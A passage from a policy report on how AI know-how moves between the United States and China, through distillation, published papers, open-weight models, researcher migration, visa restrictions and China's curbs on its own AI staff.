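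Uren doubts that anything short of such a ban would affect the market much, because it has so many ordinary paying customers and training data is only a by-product. He considers penalties on specific companies more promising. Anthropic has pointed out that Alibaba has something to lose, since it sells shares in New York and does business in the United States. Most independent Chinese laboratories have no such exposure, nor does a transfer station that can reopen under another name. The bill against distillers that a House committee approved in April must still pass both chambers before it can give the government any new power.

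American officials also raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment. On 23 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert campaigns on an industrial scale. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation in mid-November, the department referred it to earlier statements, including Bessent's.

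## What publication and open-weight models pass on

Anyone can read a published paper or download an open-weight model without asking, whereas Chinese developers needed false accounts and resellers to copy Claude. Nearly every Chinese language model uses some version of the transformer, which Google published in 2017. Since about 2024, American laboratories have also used a good deal of what Chinese laboratories publish.

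### What each kind of release contains

A research paper explains a method and reports how well it worked. The result can be as useful as the explanation, because other laboratories then know which idea is worth their computing time. Papers usually leave out the training data, many of the settings and the failed attempts. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 reasoning model revealed more than most by describing two approaches that the company had tried and abandoned.

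A code release specifies details that a paper describes loosely. In February 2025 DeepSeek published some of the software it uses to move data between chips when training and running its models. Another developer with similar Nvidia chips could use it immediately.

Anyone who downloads a model's open weights gets its finished ability and can run or adapt the model. They can also see its design and the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, which makes open-weight models the easiest kind to distil. But weights don't reveal what data the developer used or how the training went. DeepSeek released R1's weights without its training data or training code, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a public project to reconstruct both. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) points out that the licence may also restrict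 what users can do with the model.

### From Google to DeepSeek

An ordinary language model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into smaller networks, called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token. The output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

where *x* represents the token, *S(x)* is the set of experts the router picked, *E*<sub>i</sub>*(x)* is the output of expert *i*, and *g*<sub>i</sub>*(x)* is the share the router gives that output. The other experts do no work, so a developer can make the model much larger without a matching rise in computing per token.

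Academic researchers proposed the mixture-of-experts design in 1991, and Google's researchers used it in a very large language model in January 2017, a few months before they published the transformer. In January 2021 Google described the Switch Transformer, which combined the two designs and had 1.6 trillion weights. Google had written its software for its own chips, but by March a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing had released a version for ordinary graphics chips. In June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced a mixture-of-experts model with 1.75 trillion weights.

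Chinese researchers thus reproduced the design at the same scale in about five months. They took much longer to turn it into a competitive product, and the Beijing model never came into wide use. In January 2024 DeepSeek, which was less than a year old, published a modified design that split the experts into many smaller ones and kept one or more always active to hold knowledge used for most tokens. DeepSeek's V3, released that December, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5 percent, for each token. DeepSeek started from Google's papers, but the version that made V3 cheap to train also drew on several years of other people's work and on DeepSeek's own.

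### What American laboratories took from DeepSeek

Knowledge about reinforcement learning has crossed the Pacific in both directions. A developer that trains a model by rewarding correct answers needs to know whether each attempt did better or worse than expected. In a method that OpenAI published in 2017, a second model, often as large as the first, learns to predict the reward. DeepSeek published a cheaper alternative in February 2024, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, and the average reward of those attempts replaces the prediction:

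$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the reward for attempt *i* out of *G*, and *A*<sub>i</sub> determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If one attempt in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, *A*<sub>i</sub> is about 1.73 for the correct attempt and about −0.58 for the others. The developer no longer has to train or store a second model.

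DeepSeek used the method for R1, and by March 2025 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle had used it for its OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights. Nvidia built its Llama-Nemotron models, released that spring, on Meta's Llama and trained them to reason partly on worked solutions that R1 generated. DeepSeek's licence expressly allows this, so Nvidia did not need the false accounts used in unauthorized distillation. The American-led *s1* team replaced the Google model's reasoning traces with R1's for the same 1,000 problems and reported better results overall.

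DeepSeek also gained from publishing. In March 2025, researchers in Singapore showed that its formula tended to make wrong answers longer, and they proposed a correction that DeepSeek could adopt for free. The Corson panel had expected open science to catch errors this way.

Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a similar exchange in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). He says that Western researchers supplied the basic architecture, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team have since changed other practices in the industry. These examples show that useful methods now move both ways, but not which country gains more.

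### How states collect openly

China was collecting foreign science systematically long before it had an AI industry. According to a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown institute that Toner heads, the system dates to statutes of 1958 and helped China develop nuclear weapons. About 100,000 people now work in it as collectors, analysts and field operatives, at every level of government. They follow foreign work through open sources, and their customers can request information on particular problems. Chinese agencies turn to open sources first, whereas American intelligence agencies mostly use them to support secret ones.

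*China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) treated this monitoring as one of several channels through which China obtains AI. CSET quotes Hannas as since calling the collection of open material "arguably the most benign aspect" of the Chinese effort. The Chinese military also collects open material. Recorded Future (2023), a security company that sells intelligence of this kind, found that the military used automated web crawlers and machine learning to gather it from foreign companies and research organisations, among other sources.

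The state network probably adds less in AI than in most fields, because the important papers are free online in English and engineers at DeepSeek or Alibaba read them without a ministry's help. Officials are more useful for finding foreign companies with something to sell.

China's Ministry of Science and Technology asks Chinese firms to fill in forms describing the technology they lack. China has more than 140 science and technology diplomats, and those in 52 countries look for foreigners who have this technology, publish what they find in a monthly bulletin, and help to arrange meetings with Chinese investors. *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) examined all 642 projects in the bulletins from 2015 to 2020 and found words related to AI or machine learning in 171 of them, or 27 percent. Examples included software that recognises objects in drone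 video.

To see whether China got what it wanted, Fedasiuk and colleagues took a random sample of 30 companies that the diplomats had named in 2015 and 2016. Fourteen had formed a partnership with a Chinese firm or otherwise exposed their intellectual property, though a few had done so before the diplomats reported on them. Eight had not, and there was too little evidence to judge the other eight. Fedasiuk and colleagues conclude that the diplomats are "largely successful", but the sample doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They counted one company because it attended a conference in Chengdu, and another because a software developer had taken an e-commerce job in Shenzhen. A third had shown its aircraft in Shanghai more than three years before the diplomats wrote about it. The study also has no comparison group, and many companies that no diplomat mentioned do business in China. None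 of the 14 was mainly an AI company, and their products included a biodegradable coffee cup and a treatment for algae in lakes.

Fedasiuk and colleagues also found that the Chinese consulate in Houston had supplied 89 percent of the American projects in the bulletin. After the United States closed the consulate in July 2020, the bulletin listed only one more American project in the period they studied. But that period included only a few months after the closure, during the pandemic, and a shorter public list doesn't mean that Chinese firms found fewer partners.

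### Military use of open weights

The best-documented military use of an American open-weight model dates from 2024. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six Chinese researchers, two of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science. The six had adapted a version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion weights into ChatBIT, a model for gathering and processing intelligence and answering military questions. In a separate paper, two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics.

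Meta's terms forbid military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorized. But Meta has few ways to enforce them on people who already have the weights. ChatBIT may have come from a model that Meta never meant to make public. Reuters calls the starting model Llama 2 but dates it to February 2023, when Meta shared the first Llama only with approved researchers. If that date is right, ChatBIT may have been built on the weights that leaked the following month.

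It is unclear how useful ChatBIT was. Its makers claimed it outperformed models about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4 but did not say how they had measured this, and Reuters could not confirm the claim. Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, dismissed its 100,000 military dialogues as "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used in ordinary training. So little data could not produce a strong model by itself, but Llama had already been through the expensive part of training, and the *s1* team improved a model considerably with 1,000 examples.

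Since then the Chinese military has had good domestic models to choose from. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Norinco, a state arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI, and that a dozen procurement notices from Chinese military bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek. The work by Unit 61716 that CNAS cites also involved DeepSeek. This evidence suggests that the Chinese military would lose little if American companies stopped releasing weights today, though it doesn't show how well the systems perform. Militaries in countries without a strong AI developer can download the same Chinese models.

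### Publishing less, and later

American and British laboratories have restricted their own publications, mainly for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers for six months and to require several approvals before publication, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now". DeepMind replied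 that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to the blogger Joshua Berkowitz.

Other companies have also become more secretive. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the most advanced models are now the least transparent, according to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026). A July 2026 preprint co-written by John Ioannidis of Stanford found that private AI companies worth more than $1 billion led one in every 1,000 AI papers published in 2025, according to the *Science* article that (Roughly) Daily reposted. That figure leaves out Google and Meta, which are publicly traded, and includes companies that only sell software, so it is a weak measure of how secretive the leading laboratories have become.

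Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of about 1.7 in six months. A rival that depended entirely on papers delayed by a six-month embargo would therefore need about 1.7 times as many chips for the same result. This is a rough upper limit on the embargo's effect. The actual penalty would be smaller because the rival has ideas of its own and can get more from products, preprints and new employees.

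OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024 without explaining how it was trained, and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025 DeepSeek and Moonshot each released a reasoning model and a paper describing their methods. Secrecy had kept OpenAI alone in the field for about four months, and then a working method was public. Its competitors had not needed a paper from OpenAI, because they could see from the product that longer reasoning improved results. DeepSeek may also have learned from the answers of OpenAI's models, as OpenAI suspects. If it did, keeping a method unpublished protects it even less.

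Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is safe, because the details a company considers trade secrets are often the ones an evaluator needs to explain a risk. РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, which relays a Reuters report of October 2026, says Anthropic and OpenAI limit what outside evaluators may publish because they fear leaks to competitors. Anthropic reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports, while OpenAI usually removes confidential information. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for independent evaluations.

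### The dispute at NeurIPS

Conferences must follow sanctions law, and in 2026 the largest academic machine learning conference applied it too broadly. On 23 March the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), run by a foundation in California, published a handbook that barred papers from sanctioned institutions. The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers several sanctions lists, The Transmitter reported. One list includes Huawei and the chip maker SMIC, but it only bars Americans from trading the companies' securities. According to Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026), the policy effectively barred both companies from submitting papers. Huawei had previously sponsored the conference.

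The China Computer Federation called for a boycott two days later, and other Chinese societies followed. On 27 March NeurIPS reversed itself. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers, apologised, and said its corrected policy matched those of other international conferences. The rule still excludes people and institutions on the main blocking list. In 2019 the engineers' association IEEE similarly barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers and lifted the ban within days.

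The apology did not end the boycott. The same day, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists, announced that it would stop paying for members to attend and would not count the conference's 2026 papers in its evaluations. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* that CAST left individual societies free to judge the papers' academic value. The Wire China reported that CAST was still holding to its decision in April. A former area chair for the conference said many of his Chinese colleagues would not submit work for fear of harming their careers, and scientific bodies were discussing how to make Chinese conferences more competitive. But the break was not complete, as the organisers listed for the December meeting include people from Peking University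 and the Chinese company Ant Group.

The rule lasted four days, and Huawei could read the papers anyway, so it cannot have kept much research from the company. It mainly gave Chinese officials a reason to build up their own conferences. If they succeed, American researchers may have less contact with the people doing some of the best work.

### Who releases weights, and who might stop

China now leads in open-weight models. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* (July 2026), Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, wrote that Chinese laboratories provide "practically all of the up-to-date open LLMs in the world". Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found a much narrower lead in downloads for the year to August 2025, with about 17 percent going to Chinese models and nearly 16 percent to American ones. Downloads measure the popularity of all models, including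 old and small ones, while Webster was describing the supply of the newest.

Chinese companies have also kept some of their best models closed. ByteDance's top model is proprietary, and in spring 2026 Alibaba withheld its strongest model for the first time, apparently for business reasons. That July, officials from the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Ten days later President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that the same speech called for "security and controllability", so it left Beijing's position largely unclear.

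In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with a consultation that ran until 15 November. The draft identifies advanced models by several thresholds, including 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, two trillion weights, and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, a thirtieth of the computing threshold, by the usual approximation of six operations per active weight per token. If a leaderboard place alone were enough, the controls could cover an efficient model however little computing it used. The ministry says foreigners could still use models through websites and paid interfaces, and that most AI technologies would remain exportable.

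Thorbecke reads the draft, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, as a sign that Beijing could stop the releases, not that it is doing so now. In practice, any controls would affect only future models, since copies of the current ones already exist worldwide.

### Would closing publication slow China?

China no longer reads much more AI research than it contributes, so closing American publication would hurt it less than it once would have. In 2025 it overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the top contributor, according to the AI World analysis that The Wire China cites. Authors based in China also led 40 percent of the 40,000 articles published that year by the Association for Computing Machinery, a large international society. These counts don't measure the value of each paper, but the American use of DeepSeek's methods shows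 that some of the Chinese work is valuable.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for methods that save computing. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. If efficiency improves threefold a year, in about 2.3 years 16,000 chips will do what 200,000 can do today. A published method that saves computing may therefore be worth more to DeepSeek than to an American company with plenty of chips. Liang had a reason to blame shortages to investors, but American officials also describe Chinese developers as short of chips.

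That shortage also gives DeepSeek a strong incentive to invent such methods itself, and its mixture-of-experts design and GRPO both save computing power. Secrecy can delay a rival only where the American method is better than anything the rival already has or will soon discover. The companies that own most of those methods have already stopped publishing them. A broader ban would mainly affect universities. American students and smaller companies would lose the papers too, because nobody can publish online for Americans alone. European and Canadian researchers would continue to publish, and so would Chinese researchers unless Beijing stopped them.

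## Researchers who move, and limits on visas

A Chinese laboratory can read American papers and buy Claude's answers through a reseller, but to get someone who has already helped build a frontier model, it must hire from abroad or wait for students to come home. Researchers also move from China to the United States, and for decades far more of them stayed after their training than went back.

### What a researcher carries

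People who have trained large models know which experiments to try as well as how a failing run looks. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who worries most about tacit knowledge such as which research questions are worth asking. In AI, that judgement saves computing power, because companies use more of it on experiments than on final training runs. A recruit who knows that an idea failed at their last employer can avoid proposing it. Explaining why might breach a duty of confidence, but a court can do little if the recruit says nothing and picks a better experiment.

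The best measurements of how returning scientists affect their colleagues' work come from fields other than AI. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises a 2026 working paper by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou, who followed publications in selective journals from 2003 to 2022. After a scientist in China first wrote a paper with someone who had returned from abroad, a citation score for the scientist's own work rose by about 8 percent that year and 15 percent three years later. All the scientists compared already had foreign co-authors, so international collaboration alone does not explain the gain. The gain was concentrated in chemistry and physics and was weak or absent in the life sciences. Nobody has repeated the study for AI, where new papers are free online and a returnee may have less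 to add.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that copied know-how, including what new staff bring, cannot make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If their recruits had brought complete training methods, the companies could have skipped many of those experiments.

### Talent programmes

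China has run schemes to bring scientists home since 2006. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008, and a version for younger researchers followed in 2011. Full-time recruits moved to China and could receive a one-off payment of a million yuan (then about $150,000) and research funding. Part-time recruits kept their jobs abroad and spent at least two months a year at a Chinese institution.

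Most of the problems came from the part-time posts, because employers in two countries could each expect the results of the same work. Joining was generally legal in the United States, but researchers with federal grants had to declare the post and the money. In November 2019, Senate investigators reported that some contracts gave the Chinese institution rights to the research or barred the recruit from disclosing the terms.

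China stopped publicising the Thousand Talents Plan in 2018, after American investigators became interested in it. Reuters reported in August 2023 that Qiming, a scheme under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had replaced it. Qiming offered signing bonuses, typically 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and help with buying a home. It did not publish the names of its recruits. The Economist puts the salaries at more than 700,000 yuan ($100,000) a year.

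That is not much by the standards of Chinese AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek pays even junior researchers between 700,000 and 1.4 million yuan a year. State programmes may matter a good deal to a chemistry professor, or to someone like Linwei Ding, who applied to one while setting up a company, but an engineer leaving Google for ByteDance hardly needs one.

The programmes seem to help the people they recruit. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Shi, Liu and Wang found that scientists in the younger programme were good but generally not the best of their generation. After returning, they published more as senior authors than similar scientists who had stayed abroad, mainly because they had more money and larger teams. China therefore gained partly by giving competent people better-funded laboratories, and foreign visa rules cannot prevent it from doing that.

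### Where top AI researchers work

The longest series of figures on AI researchers comes from MacroPolo, a now-closed research group at the Paulson Institute. Its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) uses authors at the NeurIPS conference to represent roughly the top fifth of the field. It used 675 authors for 2019 and 867 for 2022, looked up their careers on LinkedIn and personal websites, and treated the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points.

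Two groups have since done the same for the 2025 conference. The Economist randomly sampled 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors. Damien Ma and Yang Binyi of Carnegie China covered 10,280 authors, about 40 percent of the total, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026).

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025, Carnegie China | 2025, The Economist |
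|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46–47% | 57% | About 50% |
| Working in or for the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 34% | 32% |
| Working in or for China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% | 37% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share working in China | 37% | 57–58% | 69% | 68% |

The 2022 figures are ranges because later accounts of that year differ. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* puts the American share at 46.4 percent, while Carnegie's earlier work puts it at 42 percent. The two 2025 studies also differ by about seven points on the share of authors who began their studies in China, but both show China ahead as an employer.

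About half of the growth in China's share of authors since 2022 came from China producing more graduates, and the rest came from a larger proportion of them working at home. By Carnegie China's figures, people who had studied in China and worked there made up about 26 percent of the conference's authors in 2022 and 39 percent in 2025. If the proportion of graduates staying had remained at 57 percent, the increase in graduates alone would have raised the figure to about 32 percent. Chinese graduates working in other countries fell from about 20 to 18 percent of authors, but the conference nearly doubled in size over the same period, so their number has probably risen.

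NeurIPS papers are also a worse measure of talent than they used to be. Chinese academics often need them for promotion, while many of the best researchers in America work for companies that now publish little. A researcher who moves from Stanford to OpenAI and stops publishing is no longer counted in the American total.

### Who stays in the United States

A better way to find out whether researchers leave is to follow a fixed group over time. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and worked or studied at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, including 41 who worked for companies and 40 who were professors. Ten had gone to Chinese institutions, and three were elsewhere.

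Because the sample is only 100 people, the true rate of return to China could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent. Even the top of that range is low for a six-year period that included a pandemic and serious talk of banning Chinese students. But the few who left mattered disproportionately. Two started companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, set up Moonshot after earning his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon.

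The Economist's figures look less reassuring. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad, 12 percent were back in China in 2019 and 28 percent in 2025. Both findings can be right, because recent graduates may return more often than people who were already settled in 2019. The Economist's count also loses anyone who stays in America and joins a secretive laboratory, which makes returning look more common than it is.

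Fewer people are also arriving. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped 89 percent since 2017 and 80 percent in the last year alone. These figures imply that the inflow had fallen by a little under half before the last year's drop. That drop may partly reflect people who have moved but not yet updated their records. According to Fortune (2026), more researchers still enter the country than leave it.

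### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), published by the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to look up everyone credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 people whose past affiliations they found, 111 had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, and 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States.

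A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added two papers. Of the 271 people it covered, 145, or 53.5 percent, had only Chinese affiliations, a slightly smaller share than before. The number with an American affiliation had risen to 80, or about 30 percent. These figures are good evidence that a company can build a leading model with a staff trained mostly in China, but not that DeepSeek relies less on foreign-trained people as it grows. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers.

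Zegart and Johnston conclude that researchers who train in America "are not retained". Their data cannot support this, because they started with the staff of a Chinese company, most of whom would live in China however many of their classmates stayed in America. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and found the opposite.

The catalogue is also unreliable for this purpose because it can merge people who share a name. The list of American institutions linked to DeepSeek's authors includes Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer, a fuel-cell manufacturer and a charity for infants. The catalogue shows DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, though published accounts of his life put his education and career in China. Zegart and Johnston take the reported average of 61 publications per author as a sign that the team was more experienced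 than people thought, but merged profiles would also produce a high average. Merging profiles can also add false foreign experience, so the wholly Chinese share is probably higher than Zegart and Johnston report. The Economist writes that none of the core contributors to R1 held a foreign degree.

But researchers who have spent their whole careers in China may still have benefited from foreign training. Many Chinese AI researchers learned from professors who had returned from America, or worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. Affiliation records don't show either influence. They also don't show why people studied abroad, so the paper's description of foreign study as a "strategic national investment" is a guess about what may have been thousands of private decisions. DeepSeek may also be unusual, since Liang has said that he prefers local graduates, while Moonshot's founder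 trained in Pittsburgh.

### Hiring from American laboratories

Chinese companies have recently hired very senior researchers from Google and OpenAI. In February 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google and helped develop Gemini, to lead basic research at its main AI unit. In December 2025 Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a researcher from OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. He had worked on Operator and Deep Research, which carry out tasks for users. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* reports that in July 2026 Tencent merged its language and multimodal model teams and put him in charge of both.

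The only figures on the trend come from three recruiters who spoke to the Financial Times in April 2026. Together they had moved about 30 researchers from the United States to China in the previous twelve months, compared with fewer than ten the year before. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported this in 이's article *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’*. Recruiters have an interest in describing a busy market, and these three see only part of it. Thirty people is a small fraction of the Chinese researchers in American AI, but their moves could still matter a lot if several of them had run the training of a frontier model.

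Accounts of Chinese pay differ. Ma says it is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's, while Lee says American packages are often two or three times as high. The recruiters say a Chinese offer is sometimes worth more after tax and living costs. Epoch AI found that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. The recruiters' claim probably applies to senior people. ByteDance and Tencent also offer them a large team to run.

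Researchers who move do not always stay. VietTimes, citing Chinese media, reports that Pang Tianyu joined Tencent from a laboratory in Singapore in February 2026 and left within nine months.

### Who gets refused a visa

The main American restriction is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from graduate study or research on a student or exchange visa if they have studied at, worked for or taken money from an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of making civilian research serve its armed forces. It exempts undergraduates. The government has never published a full list of these institutions.

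By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas, and in fiscal year 2021 it refused 1,964 applications under the proclamation. Researchers at CSET estimated in early 2021 that the proclamation could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16 to 27 percent of the Chinese students starting American graduate programs in science and engineering. Refusals may have fallen short of that estimate because of the pandemic, or because people who expected to be refused did not apply.

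The rule is based on a person's past institutions and takes little account of what they want to study. It mostly affects graduates of universities with close ties to the defence industry, such as Beihang in Beijing. Tsinghua, which supplied 4 percent of NeurIPS authors in 2025, is not generally thought to be one of them. The rule therefore misses much of the talent that Chinese AI companies compete for, though it may well keep some future weapons engineers out of American laboratories.

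In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced a much broader policy, under which the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or in "critical fields". The United States then had about 266,000 Chinese students. Two weeks later, during trade talks, Trump said that Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. The State Department did not say how many visas it had revoked under Rubio's announcement. The threat may have had more effect than the revocations, but interest in studying in the United States was already falling. A careers adviser at Tsinghua told the Financial Times that about half of its engineering graduates had applied to American doctoral programmes before the pandemic, but only about 20 percent had done so recently.

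Britain checks individuals before they apply for a visa. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, foreigners who want to do postgraduate study or research in sensitive subjects, including AI, need a certificate from the Foreign Office. Citizens of the EU, the United States and a few other allies are exempt. The scheme dates from 2007 and originally covered weapons of mass destruction. Britain extended it to advanced conventional weapons in 2020 and to working researchers in 2021. The Guardian reported that rejections of Chinese applicants rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022.

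The Dutch government published a draft law in 2025 that would screen people before they could work with sensitive technology at a university. The government expected to screen about 8,000 people a year, which worried universities that compete for staff with countries where hiring is faster.

None of these governments has published an estimate of how much its refusals slowed China, but there is some evidence on where the students go. In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Flynn, Glennon and colleagues found that as tensions grew after 2016, Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme and more likely to choose another English-speaking country. They measured the effect of the wider political climate, not just visa rules, but their finding suggests that a refusal by one country partly benefits its allies, unless they refuse the same people.

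### Does a refusal help or hurt China?

Refusing a Chinese student a visa may limit what they learn, but it probably also means they will work in China rather than stay in America after their degree. CSET found that through 2018 about nine in ten Chinese nationals with American AI doctorates stayed for at least five years. Across all of science and engineering, the rate has since fallen to roughly 83 percent.

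Suppose the United States admits 100 Chinese doctoral students. At a stay rate of 83 percent, it keeps 83 and, if all the others go home, China gets 17 with American training. If it refuses all 100 and they study and work at home, China gets 100 researchers with Chinese training. The refusal leaves China worse off only if

$$(1-s)\,v > h$$

where *s* is the share of admitted students who stay abroad, *v* is how many home-trained researchers one American-trained returnee is worth to China, and *h* is the share of refused students who end up working in China. The table gives the value *v* must exceed.

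| Stay rate | If all refused students work in China | If half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 5 |
| 83% | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.6 |

For an ordinary student, then, the American training would have to make a returnee worth almost six home-trained researchers. A doctorate is unlikely to add that much now that Tsinghua and DeepSeek train people well themselves. Whatever the value of *v*, the United States has given up 83 researchers. About 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a first degree from a Chinese university.

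Supporters of restriction have two good replies. First, averages hide exceptional people. A single Yang Zhilin might be worth dozens of ordinary graduates, although no visa officer could have picked him out at 22. Second, returnees improve the people around them. In the study of returning scientists, the citation scores of local scientists who had never worked with a returnee were roughly 17 percent higher for each additional returnee. In a group of 30, that would be like adding five researchers, and the returnee would just about reach the break-even value. But the study covered other sciences and found only a correlation, and institutions that attract returnees may have been improving anyway.

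The example also treats everyone who stays as harmless. Ding stayed, became a permanent resident, and copied Google's files.

Visa refusals make sense in the case shown in the bottom row of the table. If a government can identify students who are very likely to go home, for instance because a military university is paying for their studies, refusing them loses few future residents and denies China something useful. Proclamation 10043 is an attempt to identify them by institution, which is crude but possible to check. A ban on everyone in "critical fields" would mostly turn away people who would have stayed.

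### China's limits on its own researchers

China now restricts travel by some of the same people. Since early 2026, leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to go abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported that Beijing had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain executives, even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and the ministry it asked for comment did not reply.

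Separate border rules took effect on 15 September. According to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), China may stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Anyone whose illegal activity abroad endangered national security faces an exit ban of six months to three years after coming home. In some cases officials need not tell the person that they are barred from leaving. Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, had alarmed the government, which ordered Meta to undo it.

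These limits suggest that Beijing thinks it now has know-how worth keeping in the country. They may also help the United States. A researcher in California who is considering an offer from Alibaba has to consider that, after moving, they would need permission to go abroad to see friends or attend a conference. Young engineers in China who want an international career have a new reason to leave before they become important enough for the rules to cover them.

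## What prosecutions and university rules changed

Visa rules don't restrict researchers who already live in the United States, so in 2018 the US government turned to criminal charges and conditions on research grants to control what they share with China. US states, Canada and the European Union have since added their own rules for universities and their funders.

### The China Initiative

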